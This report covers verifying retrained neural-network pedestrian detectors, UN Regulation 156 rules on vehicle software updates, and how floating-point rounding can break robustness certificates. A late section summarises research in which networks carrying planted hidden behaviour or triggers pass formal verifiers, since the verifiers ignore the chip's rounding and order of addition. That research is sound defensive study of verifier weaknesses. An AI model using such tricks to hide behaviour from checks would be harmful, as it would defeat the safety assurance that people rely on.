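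Suppose a neuron's input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the old proof allows its output to lie between 0.5 and 0.9, and retraining raises its weight from 1.3 to 1.4. The output now lies between 0.56 and 0.84, so the old range still holds. With a weight of 1.6, the output could reach 0.96 and the check would fail. The verifier would then compute a wider range and carry it through later layers until the result fits inside an old range. If it never does, the verifier may have to start over.

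Cheng and Yan tested this on a one-tenth-scale car whose network takes a camera image and outputs the next point to steer towards. They fine-tuned the network four times in succession, keeping the convolutional layers fixed. Verifying the new versions took 4.2%, 4.7%, 8.5% and 37.5% of the time needed to verify the original. These figures count only the slower of two parallel checks, so the total computation could be up to twice as large.

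They also handled new images from the track that produced values outside the verified ranges, by widening the ranges and repeating the proof in 0.2% to 5.3% of the original time. The old ranges are often wider than necessary. In one example, widening the input range raises a neuron's interval bound from 12 to 12.4, which is outside the old range, but an exact calculation shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2.

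However, the proof covers only the layers after the convolutions. It starts from the range of values the convolutional layers produced on recorded images, plus a buffer. It doesn't show which changes to an image keep the values in that range, so it doesn't certify the robustness of the whole network.

### Proof templates

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, store a more general result called a template. A template is a set of ranges for the values at one hidden layer, within which the rest of the network provably gives the right label. Their tool, FANC, runs an image through the old network up to that layer and widens the ranges around the resulting values as long as the proof still succeeds.

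For the new network, FANC first checks that the template still leads to the right label. It then propagates each perturbation set only as far as the template's layer. If the resulting ranges fit inside the template, the proof is complete. Otherwise, FANC continues to the output as an ordinary verifier would.

In the paper's example, two neurons compute 5x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₁ − 5x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4. Their ranges are 1.5 to 2.5 and −2 to −1, which fit inside a template of 0.5 to 3.5 and −2 to 1. If an update changes the second neuron to 5x₁ − 6x₂, its range becomes −2.4 to −1.3, which no longer fits. To avoid such failures, before checking the template on the new network, FANC compares the two networks' values on the unmodified image and widens the template for the neurons that need it.

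Templates are most useful when one image needs many proofs. A patch of 2 by 2 pixels can be in 729 positions on an MNIST image, and a single template may cover most of them. Ugare and colleagues tested four network architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10. FANC verified quantized versions up to 4.1 times as fast as the ordinary verifier, with a median speedup of 1.55 times. For versions with 10% to 90% of their weights pruned, the maximum speedup was 2.8 times and the median was 1.48.

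FANC requires the two networks to have the same architecture but sets no fixed limit on how much the weights can change. It measures closeness as the largest relative difference between the networks' values at any layer, over a set of test images. A large difference makes a match less likely but can't make the proof wrong.

When matches are rare, using templates adds more time than it saves. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) give a simple model of the saving in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. Suppose a ten-layer network has a template after layer 4 and 90% of the queries match. The verifier skips 90% of the work in the last six layers, or 54% of the total, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast before overhead. With no matches, it does all the usual work plus the overhead.

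The templates were tested on many queries about the same network, without changing its weights. Verification ran at 0.86 to 1.91 times its normal speed, and the results depended heavily on how the network was trained. On an MNIST network with certified training against patches, 87% of queries matched a template. On one trained on attacked images, only 0.5% did, and verification ran at 0.91 times normal speed. Choosing the template layers from a sample of 200 queries raised this to 1.17 times. A developer could run a similar trial after retraining, before deciding whether to use the old templates.

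### Reusing the search tree

A complete verifier usually splits a problem it can't solve directly into smaller cases. Simple intervals were too wide for the toy network from the first section, but splitting the brightness range in half tightens them. The tree below shows the lower bound on the margin for "pedestrian" in each case, first with the old weight of 2 in h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1) and then with two possible new weights.

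```
Brightness           Weight 2   Weight 2.05   Weight 2.1
0.40–0.60             −0.10       −0.13         −0.16
├─ 0.40–0.50           0.10        0.08          0.05
└─ 0.50–0.60           0.00       −0.03         −0.06
   ├─ 0.50–0.55        0.10        0.07          0.05
   └─ 0.55–0.60        0.05        0.02         −0.01
```

The original proof takes five calculations and ends with three cases that have positive margins. If retraining changes the weight to 2.05, the verifier can check only these three cases, and all of them still hold. With a weight of 2.1, the last case fails, but splitting it once more completes the proof in five calculations, compared with seven from scratch. With a weight of 2.2, "road" scores highest at a brightness of 0.6, so the new network isn't robust and the search finds the counterexample.

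*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) builds this idea into a tool called IVAN. Images have too many pixels for splitting the input to work well, so IVAN splits neurons instead. Each split creates two cases, one where the value inside max(0, ·) is negative and one where it is zero or positive. IVAN removes splits that barely improved the old bounds and favours those that helped most. In the paper's example, the original proof takes nine calculations, reusing its final cases takes five, and removing an unhelpful split reduces this to three.

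Reusing the cases is safe because together they cover every input, whatever the weights are. Other things a verifier learns can depend on the weights. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that records combinations of neuron states that can't occur together, which speeds up related queries on the same network by up to 1.9 times. A weight change could make such a combination possible, so the verifier couldn't simply reuse that record after retraining.

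The table shows IVAN's speed relative to verification from scratch. The last three columns are for networks with a random change of the stated size to every weight.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
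| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The largest gain was on a hard case that took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN. With a 10% change, starting from the old tree was slower than starting over for four of the five networks. IVAN treats quantization only as a change in the weights, so its proofs for the 8-bit versions don't cover the rounding of activations.

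If only the last layer changes, the old proof can sometimes replace the new one entirely. Ugare and colleagues prove that the same tree still works if the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squares, is at most

δ = m / (‖C‖ × η)

Here m is the smallest margin in the old proof, η is the greatest possible length of the vector entering the last layer, and ‖C‖ is √2 when comparing two classes. With a margin of 0.3 and a length of 10, δ is about 0.021. If that change is spread evenly over 5,120 weights, each can move by only 0.0003. The result is a version of the margin argument that computes the deviation from the weight change.

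### Proving that the old and new networks agree

Developers often validate a network, then prune and retrain it before deployment. Teuber and colleagues address this case with VeryDiff, a tool that uses difference propagation to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. The two networks must have the same number of layers, but the layers can have different widths.

The most obvious property to prove is that both networks choose the same label for every input in a region. Teuber and colleagues show that deciding this is coNP-complete, as hard as ordinary verification of ReLU networks, and that tracking the difference between the two networks doesn't help. Even a small bound on that difference doesn't guarantee the same label where two scores are almost equal.

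They therefore require agreement only where the old network's confidence reaches a chosen level. A confidence of 90%, for example, guarantees a margin of at least 2.2. If VeryDiff proves that retraining reduces the margin by less than 2.2 everywhere in the region, the new network gives the same label wherever the old one is at least 90% confident.

One such proof could preserve many certificates. If the old network keeps a confidence of 90% throughout a certified perturbation set, and the set lies inside the region, then the new network is robust there too, without a separate robustness proof. The developer has to verify the agreement after every update, but doesn't have to verify each image again. Where the old network was confident enough, agreement also rules out negative flips, which are inputs that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

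VeryDiff proved more than four times as many of these confidence-based properties as α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, it was typically more than 300 times as fast. There is no fixed limit on the weight change, because the proof depends on how far the outputs move, and a small weight change can move them more than a large one.

An agreement proof is difficult for a carmaker to use because retraining is supposed to change some answers. If the old network classifies a half-hidden pedestrian as road with 95% confidence, the update should correct this, and the proof should fail for any region containing that image. The developer would have to exclude such situations from the region, but they are hard to describe as ranges of pixel values.

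### Certifying a region of weights in advance

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does the verification before the update. The method computes an interval for each weight, such that any network with all its weights inside their intervals meets a chosen requirement. After retraining, it moves any weight outside its interval to the nearest endpoint. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method the developer used.

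Suppose the weight w in h₁ of the toy network has an interval from 1.9 to 2.1. At a brightness of 0.6, the margin for "pedestrian" is 1.3 − 0.6w, so it is at least 0.04 throughout the interval. If retraining raised the weight to 2.2, the margin would be −0.02 and the label would change to "road". Moving the weight back to 2.1 keeps the label "pedestrian" without another proof.

The method finds the intervals by bound propagation, using ranges for the weights instead of the pixels. It gradually enlarges the region while penalizing violations of the requirement, saves several candidate regions, and certifies each at the end. When the network is updated repeatedly, each new region must also fit inside the earlier ones, which leaves less room for further changes. A developer who has stored data from earlier tasks can compute a fresh region around the current weights.

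The requirement in the experiments is average accuracy on earlier data. Because the developer checks it on a finite sample, the guarantee includes a statistical allowance:

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With N = 10,000 images and a failure probability β of 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. If the bound gives at least 95% accuracy on the sample for every network in the region, the developer can claim at least 93.8% for the population the sample came from. Networks in the region can still label individual images differently. The guarantee doesn't cover perturbed images, so it can't replace a robustness certificate. Extending it to them would require intervals for the pixels and the weights at the same time, which would loosen the bounds and shrink the region.

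On MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated all the weights of a small network with two convolutional layers. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to compute the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, they used the larger ResNet-18 but updated only its final classifier. Because bounds loosen with depth, the early layers of a deep network can have almost no room to change.

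A certified region is useful only if it contains a good solution to the new task. In one MNIST test, a network trained within the region reached 20% accuracy on new digits. Accuracy rose to 73% when the method received a small sample of the new task in advance and held fixed the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for that task. Carmakers might have such a sample if they already know which situations the next update should improve.

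### How far retraining moves the weights

None of these experiments measures a full retraining run on fleet data. Cheng and Yan came closest by fine-tuning a small car's network with most of the image processing fixed. Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on quantized and randomly altered networks rather than fine-tuned ones, though they argue that a random 2% change in every weight alters a network more than practical fine-tuning does.

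A rough calculation suggests that longer retraining can change weights by well over 2%. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, typically moves a weight by up to about the learning rate in each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight of 0.05 can move by 2% in ten steps if they all go in the same direction, or in about 100 steps if the directions are random. After 10,000 random steps, the typical movement is 0.01, or 20% of the weight, which is twice the largest change in IVAN's tests. A lower learning rate or a shorter run would reduce the movement.

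Simulating retraining with random changes can also understate its effect. If a neuron adds 1,000 equal terms and each changes independently by about 2%, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.06%. If retraining moves all the terms in the same direction, the sum moves by the full 2%. Carrying a proof over to a network trained from a different random starting point is even harder, because its neurons have no particular correspondence to the old ones. The old search tree would still be valid if the architecture were the same, but there would be little reason to expect its splits to help.

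Developers can limit the problem by retraining only the last few layers. The old proof's ranges for the earlier layers then remain valid for each certified image, so the verifier needs to check only the retrained layers. However, retraining the last layers can't recover features that the earlier layers miss, such as those that distinguish an unfamiliar vehicle from its background.

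## Controlling the update process under UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089

No proof method yet covers a full-size detector, and carmakers keep retraining theirs, so regulators concentrate on how a manufacturer prepares, checks and distributes each update. Many countries require type approval, in which an authority confirms that a vehicle type meets the regulations before the manufacturer may sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, adds rules for software that changes after this approval. It applies to cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates.

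UN Regulation 156 defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system, and an update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. Weights and quantization scales are digital data, so a retrained or recalibrated network and a newly compiled engine all count as updates once the manufacturer sends them to vehicles. The regulation has no special rules for neural networks.

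### What the manufacturer must have in place

The manufacturer needs a software update management system, a documented set of procedures for handling updates. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. If the certificate expires, existing type approvals stay valid.

Under these procedures, the manufacturer must identify every software version of an approved system and the hardware it runs on. For each version, the manufacturer stores integrity validation data, such as a hash (a short value computed from a file that almost certainly changes if the file does). The manufacturer uses other procedures to determine which systems depend on the updated one, which vehicles should receive the update, and whether the update is compatible with their last known configuration.

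The manufacturer must also assess and record whether the update affects an approved system, changes a function, or affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. For each update, it documents the purpose, the systems the update may affect, and whether it sought an approval. It must confirm that the update passed verification and validation.

At the audit, the manufacturer must show that its processes for verifying and validating the software are "appropriate". UN Regulation 156 doesn't define "appropriate", name a test or set a pass mark. The manufacturer must also protect updates against manipulation before and during delivery. UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity more broadly.

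### What the vehicle must do

The vehicle must accept only authentic, unaltered updates. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start installing only if it has enough power to finish the update and to recover if the update fails. If installing an update while driving may be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during installation.

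Before installation, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user what the update is for, which functions it changes, how long it takes and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded. The authority, or a testing organization it appoints, uses a sample vehicle to check that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented.

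These requirements protect the installation. If a new network installs correctly but misses more pedestrians than the old one, the update hasn't failed in the regulation's sense, so the vehicle doesn't have to return to the old version. The hash only shows that the vehicle received the file the manufacturer sent.

### RXSWIN

An RXSWIN, or RX Software Identification Number, identifies the software relevant to a vehicle's approval under one UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number. UN Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars, so its identifier would be R152SWIN.

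For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions and their hashes before and after every update. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the vehicle's diagnostic port and look up which software should be present. If the vehicle doesn't store the RXSWIN, the inspector reads the software versions instead.

The original text requires a new RXSWIN only if a software change leads to an extension of the type approval or to a new approval. Two cars can therefore have different detector weights and the same RXSWIN. The difference would show in the hashes in the register.

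### The 01 series of amendments

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a revised version of the regulation, the 01 series of amendments, in November 2025. *UN R156*, a page on the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, gives the vote as 42 in favour and none against. The revised version became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026).

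The original regulation sets requirements for vehicle types that use an RXSWIN but doesn't require every manufacturer to use one. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the 01 series makes an RXSWIN mandatory for software updates after registration. Related rules let manufacturers apply for separate software approvals for new and already registered vehicles, for instance when the hardware in production changes. Authorities should avoid repeating tests where possible.

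As interpreted in a working document summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the new requirement would make the manufacturer have an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during an update, unless it plans no software updates for that system. If emergency braking and lane keeping shared a detector, both approvals would need one. This would make it easier to trace which approvals new weights affect, but it wouldn't require testing them.

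An interpretation document explains how manufacturers can demonstrate compliance. A revision dated April 2026 adapts it to the 01 series and refers to ISO 24089:2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) lists the revision as under formal review by the World Forum, which had scheduled it for its June meeting. The guidance is not mandatory. When the first version was being prepared in 2020, the responsible working party agreed that the document shouldn't add requirements indirectly, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3*.

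### What ISO 24089 adds

ISO 24089 ("Road vehicles – Software update engineering") turns the regulation's fairly general duties into engineering tasks. It covers the organization, individual projects, servers and other infrastructure, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that distributes it. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the United Kingdom's approval authority, calls it the closest applicable standard. A 2025 amendment to the interpretation document, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), matches the regulation's requirements with parts of the standard.

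ISO 24089 gives manufacturers a recognized way to organize their work and prepare for the audit, but its scope excludes the development of vehicle functions. For a pedestrian detector, it covers how the manufacturer assembles, checks and distributes the package containing the new weights, but not how developers trained the network or how much noise it should tolerate. The functional safety standard ISO 26262 has separate rules for tools such as compilers.

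### New weights for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker retrains the pedestrian detector used by an emergency braking system to recognize more half-hidden pedestrians, without changing its architecture or the braking software. The table shows how Regulation 156 applies to this update.

| Assessment | Result for the new weights |
|---|---|
| Software and hardware versions | The new engine gets its own version and hash. Cars with different chips may need different engines. |
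| Dependencies | Lane keeping or adaptive cruise control may use the same network. |
| Compatibility | The manufacturer checks the last known chip, camera and supporting software of the target cars. |
| Approved systems | The update affects emergency braking, which has an approval under Regulation 152. |
| Functions and test results | The function is the same, but the manufacturer must consider whether the old test results still cover the car. |
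| Safe operation | A missed pedestrian or unnecessary braking could cause a crash. |
| Verification and validation | The manufacturer runs its own tests and confirms that the update passed. |

The assessment of the old test results comes closest to checking whether earlier evidence is still valid. Engineers can compare a new brake disc's dimensions and materials with those of the old one, but retraining may change every weight in a network while the car still brakes correctly in all the approval tests. Regulation 156 gives no criterion for deciding when such a change invalidates the old results.

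The manufacturer could repeat the emergency braking tests, in which a car approaches a pedestrian dummy on a track. Unlike a certificate for the full-precision network, these tests use the compiled engine on the car's own chip, with its own camera. But they cover few situations. If the new network failed in 1% of comparable runs, it would still have an 82% chance of passing 20 runs in a row.

### When the approval must change

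The manufacturer must involve the authority if the update changes the approved characteristics of the braking system or makes the approval documents incorrect. Regulation 156 has a clause like this for changes to the update process, and other approval regulations have similar ones. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or require a further test report. If it extends the braking approval, the manufacturer also changes the R152SWIN.

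If the manufacturer concludes that the old results still cover the car and that the approval documents remain correct, the approval doesn't need an extension and the R152SWIN stays the same. The manufacturer records its reasoning and can distribute the new weights without first showing the authority any test of the new network. The authority can inspect the records later and disagree.

The approval application under Regulation 156 also contains little about the network. The form in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the management system's certificate number and documents on the security and safety of the update process. It also requires an explanation of how the manufacturer protects the RXSWIN and informs users, but none of these items describes how well the software works.

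The manufacturer can keep additional material itself but must open it for inspection during approval and keep it for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. It must also provide records of later updates when an authority requests them. The records must include confirmation that the update passed its tests, but they don't have to include the results, so an authority that wants to compare the old and new detectors has to request the data.

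Manufacturers and suppliers can't withhold this information just because it contains trade secrets. The regulation requires them to disclose enough for the authority to carry out its checks, and the authority must keep the information confidential. However, a carmaker that buys a finished inference engine from a supplier may not have the original weights or calibration images, and the regulation doesn't specifically require it to obtain them.

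### Whether anyone must measure robustness again

Regulation 156 doesn't require a manufacturer to measure a network's robustness after an update, either at full precision or on the compiled engine. The manufacturer has to consider whether its approval tests still apply, but those tests usually don't include robustness certification. If the original approval didn't include a robustness certificate, an update that invalidates the certificate doesn't make the approval documents wrong.

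The regulation does provide one argument for testing the compiled engine. It requires appropriate verification and validation for "the software used in the vehicle", which is the engine rather than the full-precision network. An auditor could reasonably reject a process that tests only the full-precision network. But ordinary accuracy tests on the engine could satisfy the requirement, even without noise, blur or attacks.

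In 2018, the Netherlands suggested developing common requirements for software verification and validation, above those for individual systems, and assessing the software against them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Software updates* (2018). This might have led to more specific rules than Regulation 156, which requires the authority to assess whether the manufacturer's processes are appropriate.

### Proposals pending in 2026

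*Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would link approval tests more closely to the software by adding software identification to 13 regulations, including those on emergency braking for cars and heavy vehicles. Manufacturers would also have to tell the testing organization, with the test reports, which hardware and software influence performance. An engineer could then see if a braking result belongs to an older set of weights.

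The working party on automated and connected vehicles discussed this proposal in September 2026 and plans to discuss a revised version at its next session. The changes listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* would extend software identification to older versions of several regulations and drop the amendments to Regulation 155. The carmakers' association OICA doubts that every regulation needs its own RXSWIN provisions. At a meeting in February, reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), it warned that such provisions could create circular references to Regulation 156.

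Another proposal would change who checks the evidence. Currently, one authority can certify a manufacturer's update process while another approves the vehicle. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed requiring the same authority to do both. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) lists the proposal as under informal review.

Germany had reported a case in which the split caused problems with assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In April, the United Kingdom commented that a change would have huge consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities. A single authority could more easily compare what the manufacturer promised in the audit with what it did in a particular update to the pedestrian detector. The authority would still have to decide whether to examine robustness.

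### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN adopted rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while they are active. Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems that cover the driving system's full life cycle (UN News, 2026), and must show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible.

The rules consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries with type approval, and a parallel global technical regulation that also suits other legal systems. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to the UN notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and it takes effect unless more than one fifth of them do.

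The required standard is high but general. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must test it in simulation, on a track and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

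A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Old robustness evidence can matter more in a safety case than it does under Regulation 156. If the safety case cites a robustness certificate to show that dirt on the lens won't hide a pedestrian, retraining leaves that claim unsupported until the manufacturer provides a new certificate or other evidence. A manufacturer that relied only on road tests would have no certificate to replace, but it would still have to show that those tests apply to the retrained network.

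This reasoning is harder to apply when a single network handles everything from perception to driving decisions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes an October presentation in which Japan proposed discussing whether such end-to-end systems need their own requirements. Japan noted the difficulty of seeing how they reach decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Retraining such a network could change driving decisions directly, so comparing pedestrian detections before and after the update wouldn't be enough.

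ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals more directly with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, training data, verification, validation and the evidence for a safety argument. It describes this work as a cycle that continues while vehicles are in use, so developers who follow it have to consider how retraining affects their earlier evidence. The specification is voluntary and doesn't create a legal duty to repeat a robustness test, though a contract or an authority's requirements could make it more binding.

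China and the United States both supported the UN's work on automated driving, but they regulate vehicles differently. China's representative told the UN working party that China's national regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for type approval. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will accept comments until at least July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, validation and improvements after deployment. It could recommend new robustness measurements after retraining, but manufacturers would not have to follow it.

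### The case for auditing the process

A process rule applies to every update, including those too small or too frequent for an authority to test. It also suits different systems, from a speed-limit reader to an automated driving system. A fixed robustness test would need different perturbations and limits for each system, and developers might train networks that pass the test but are no more robust in other ways.

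There is also a practical reason not to require a robustness certificate by law. Exact verification cannot yet handle production detectors, so a strict requirement would either prevent carmakers from using their current detectors or let them certify only a much smaller part of the system. However, an authority can start auditing version control, testing and recovery procedures now.

Delays can also lead to deaths. Suppose a defect in the old detector causes one collision per 500 million kilometres, and a million affected cars each drive 1,000 kilometres a month. The defect would then cause two collisions a month, so if a new approval took three months, the fleet would have six more collisions before it received the update. This assumes that the update fixes the defect and introduces no new one.

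In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed going further in this direction with an "AI Management System" that would cover data, model development, validation, changes and monitoring in operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system would avoid the need for product-specific AI tests and for a new approval whenever a model changes. It would give auditors a clearer reason than Regulation 156 does to examine how developers selected the training data and compared two versions of a network.

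### How a sound process can approve a weaker network

A manufacturer can follow every procedure and still release a less robust network. Suppose the old detector finds 96.0% of the pedestrians in a test collection and the new one finds 96.8%. The engineers identify the versions, check the dependencies, repeat the track tests and record that the update passed. But with slight camera noise, the old detector would have found 94% and the new one only 88%. If the validation plan doesn't include noise, the engineers won't discover this, even though all their records are accurate.

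An auditor can find a missing test only if they know to look for it and consider it necessary. Because the word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, one authority can insist on robustness tests while another accepts a process without them. Two manufacturers with the same certificate may therefore have very different evidence about their detectors.

Monitoring vehicles on the road may later reveal that a network has become weaker. The European Commission has studied indicators for such monitoring using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to the same GlobalAutoRegs catalogue. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is useful for detecting dangerous driving, but a similar indicator for pedestrians could fail if it relied on the detector's own output, because the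 car may not record a near miss with a pedestrian it didn't detect. Monitoring also can't reveal a weakness to an attack that nobody has yet attempted.

Manufacturers could address part of this objection without a change in the law by running the old and new compiled engines on the same perturbed images and setting a limit on how much performance may fall for each kind of perturbation. With 50,000 images and ten perturbed versions of each, the two engines would need a million runs in total. At 30 runs a second, one vehicle computer would finish in just over nine hours. An authority could ask for the results during an audit and check whether the manufacturer had chosen the limits before seeing the results.

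## Whether rounding errors invalidate a robustness certificate

According to the margin argument, rounding causes only small deviations, which a wide enough margin absorbs. Critics reply that most verifiers prove their results for real numbers, so a certificate can be false for the floating-point network even before quantization. Researchers have used rounding errors to refute certificates, but mainly for images with almost no margin or for networks whose weights an attacker had chosen.

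### Order and precision

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Whole numbers up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, fit exactly, but just above that only every second whole number does. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 falls halfway between two available numbers, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 2²⁴. The result of a short calculation therefore depends on the format and on the order of the steps:

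(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0 in 32-bit arithmetic

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 1 in 64-bit arithmetic

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1 in both

Floating-point addition is not associative, so regrouping the terms of a sum can change the result. Different kernels group the terms of a long sum differently. A verifier can't try every grouping, since even ten terms can be grouped in about 34 million ways.

Rounding errors change an ordinary network's scores by tiny, irregular amounts. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed one pixel value by up to a millionth and plotted how far the scores moved. No neuron switched on or off, but accumulated rounding errors alone made the scores jump up and down instead of changing smoothly.

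### Certificates for images with almost no margin

Jia and Rinard used these jumps to refute certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They took an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to find which neighbour of the darkened image had the smallest margin. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that neighbour's pixel values, staying within the certified radius, until the real network misclassified it.

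They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, and found a wrongly classified neighbour in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from the 64 cases that used the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors. The other 50 came from the 256 cases that used the other four implementations.

The largest score gap that the random changes closed was 0.00032. A developer who required a margin of 0.01 would have rejected all of these images, so the experiment doesn't refute the margin argument. It shows that a complete verifier's verdict of "robust", given without a margin, is unreliable when the scores are nearly tied. But Jia and Rinard warn against relying on a fixed threshold, because someone who controls the weights can scale up the scores, which also scales up the rounding errors.

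Incomplete verifiers have some protection because their bounds are loose. CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it issued no false certificates for the darkened images. Jia and Rinard then designed a small network that CROWN certified, and they found a counterexample for all five implementations.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks that a complete verifier reported as robust despite a hidden trigger, as Murray recounts in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). By then it was clear that an attacker could exploit the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic, but researchers could still hope that more careful verifiers would account for it.

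### Theoretical and practical soundness

More careful verifiers already used directed rounding. They round lower limits down and upper limits up, so their own rounding errors can only widen the bounds. This makes a verifier theoretically sound, meaning its bounds contain the output exact arithmetic would give. A verifier is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can give, whatever precision and order of operations the network uses.

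Szasz (2025), in slides marked with the name of the automotive supplier Continental, uses a sum of three numbers to show that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness. The exact sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 is 2⁵³ + 2. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, whole numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so adding the 1s to 2⁵³ one at a time gives 2⁵³.

| Order of addition | 64-bit result | Bounds with directed rounding |
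|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

All three intervals contain the exact sum, so they are all theoretically sound. But if the verifier adds the two ones first and the vehicle's chip doesn't, the verifier's interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2, while the chip gets 2⁵³. Directed rounding can't prevent this, because it accounts only for rounding errors in the verifier's own order of addition.

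An error bound that holds for any order of addition covers both results. The standard summation bound allows an error of about 2 here, which gives an interval from about 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 however the verifier groups the terms. But the interval is this wide even when the chip adds the numbers exactly.

Szasz and co-workers tested real verifiers by planting hidden behaviour in networks. Broadly, a few neurons calculate a sum that depends on the precision or order of the additions, and the network misbehaves only where this sum differs from the verifier's. All ten verifier configurations missed two of the planted behaviours. Szasz and co-workers conclude that no existing verifier is sound for floating-point networks and that verification must account for the deployment environment.

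The test shows that these verifiers can be wrong, which is enough to refute a claim of practical soundness. It gives little evidence of how often they are wrong about networks that nobody has tampered with, because nothing in ordinary training favors a sum that includes two ones and a number of about nine quadrillion.

Many verifiers aren't even theoretically sound. Tsao and Talbot note in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that few use directed rounding, and that the GPU version of the verifier PyRAT lacks the numerical soundness of its ordinary version. Murray writes that α,β-CROWN and several other well-known verifiers assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

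### Trained weights and altered weights

Murray's experiments separate the two situations by testing ordinary networks and then altered versions of the same networks. They concern Lipschitz-based certification, a fast method that needs only one number per pair of classes. This number, the Lipschitz constant L, limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. An image is robust up to a radius ε if

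margin > L × ε

If the margin is 0.90, the constant is 2 and the radius is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.60. It therefore stays positive, and the certificate holds. The radius is measured as in randomized smoothing.

The constant usually overestimates the true change by a lot, and this excess might be enough to absorb any rounding errors. Murray tested this on a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and that its developers had formally verified, so the only remaining source of error was rounding in the network itself.

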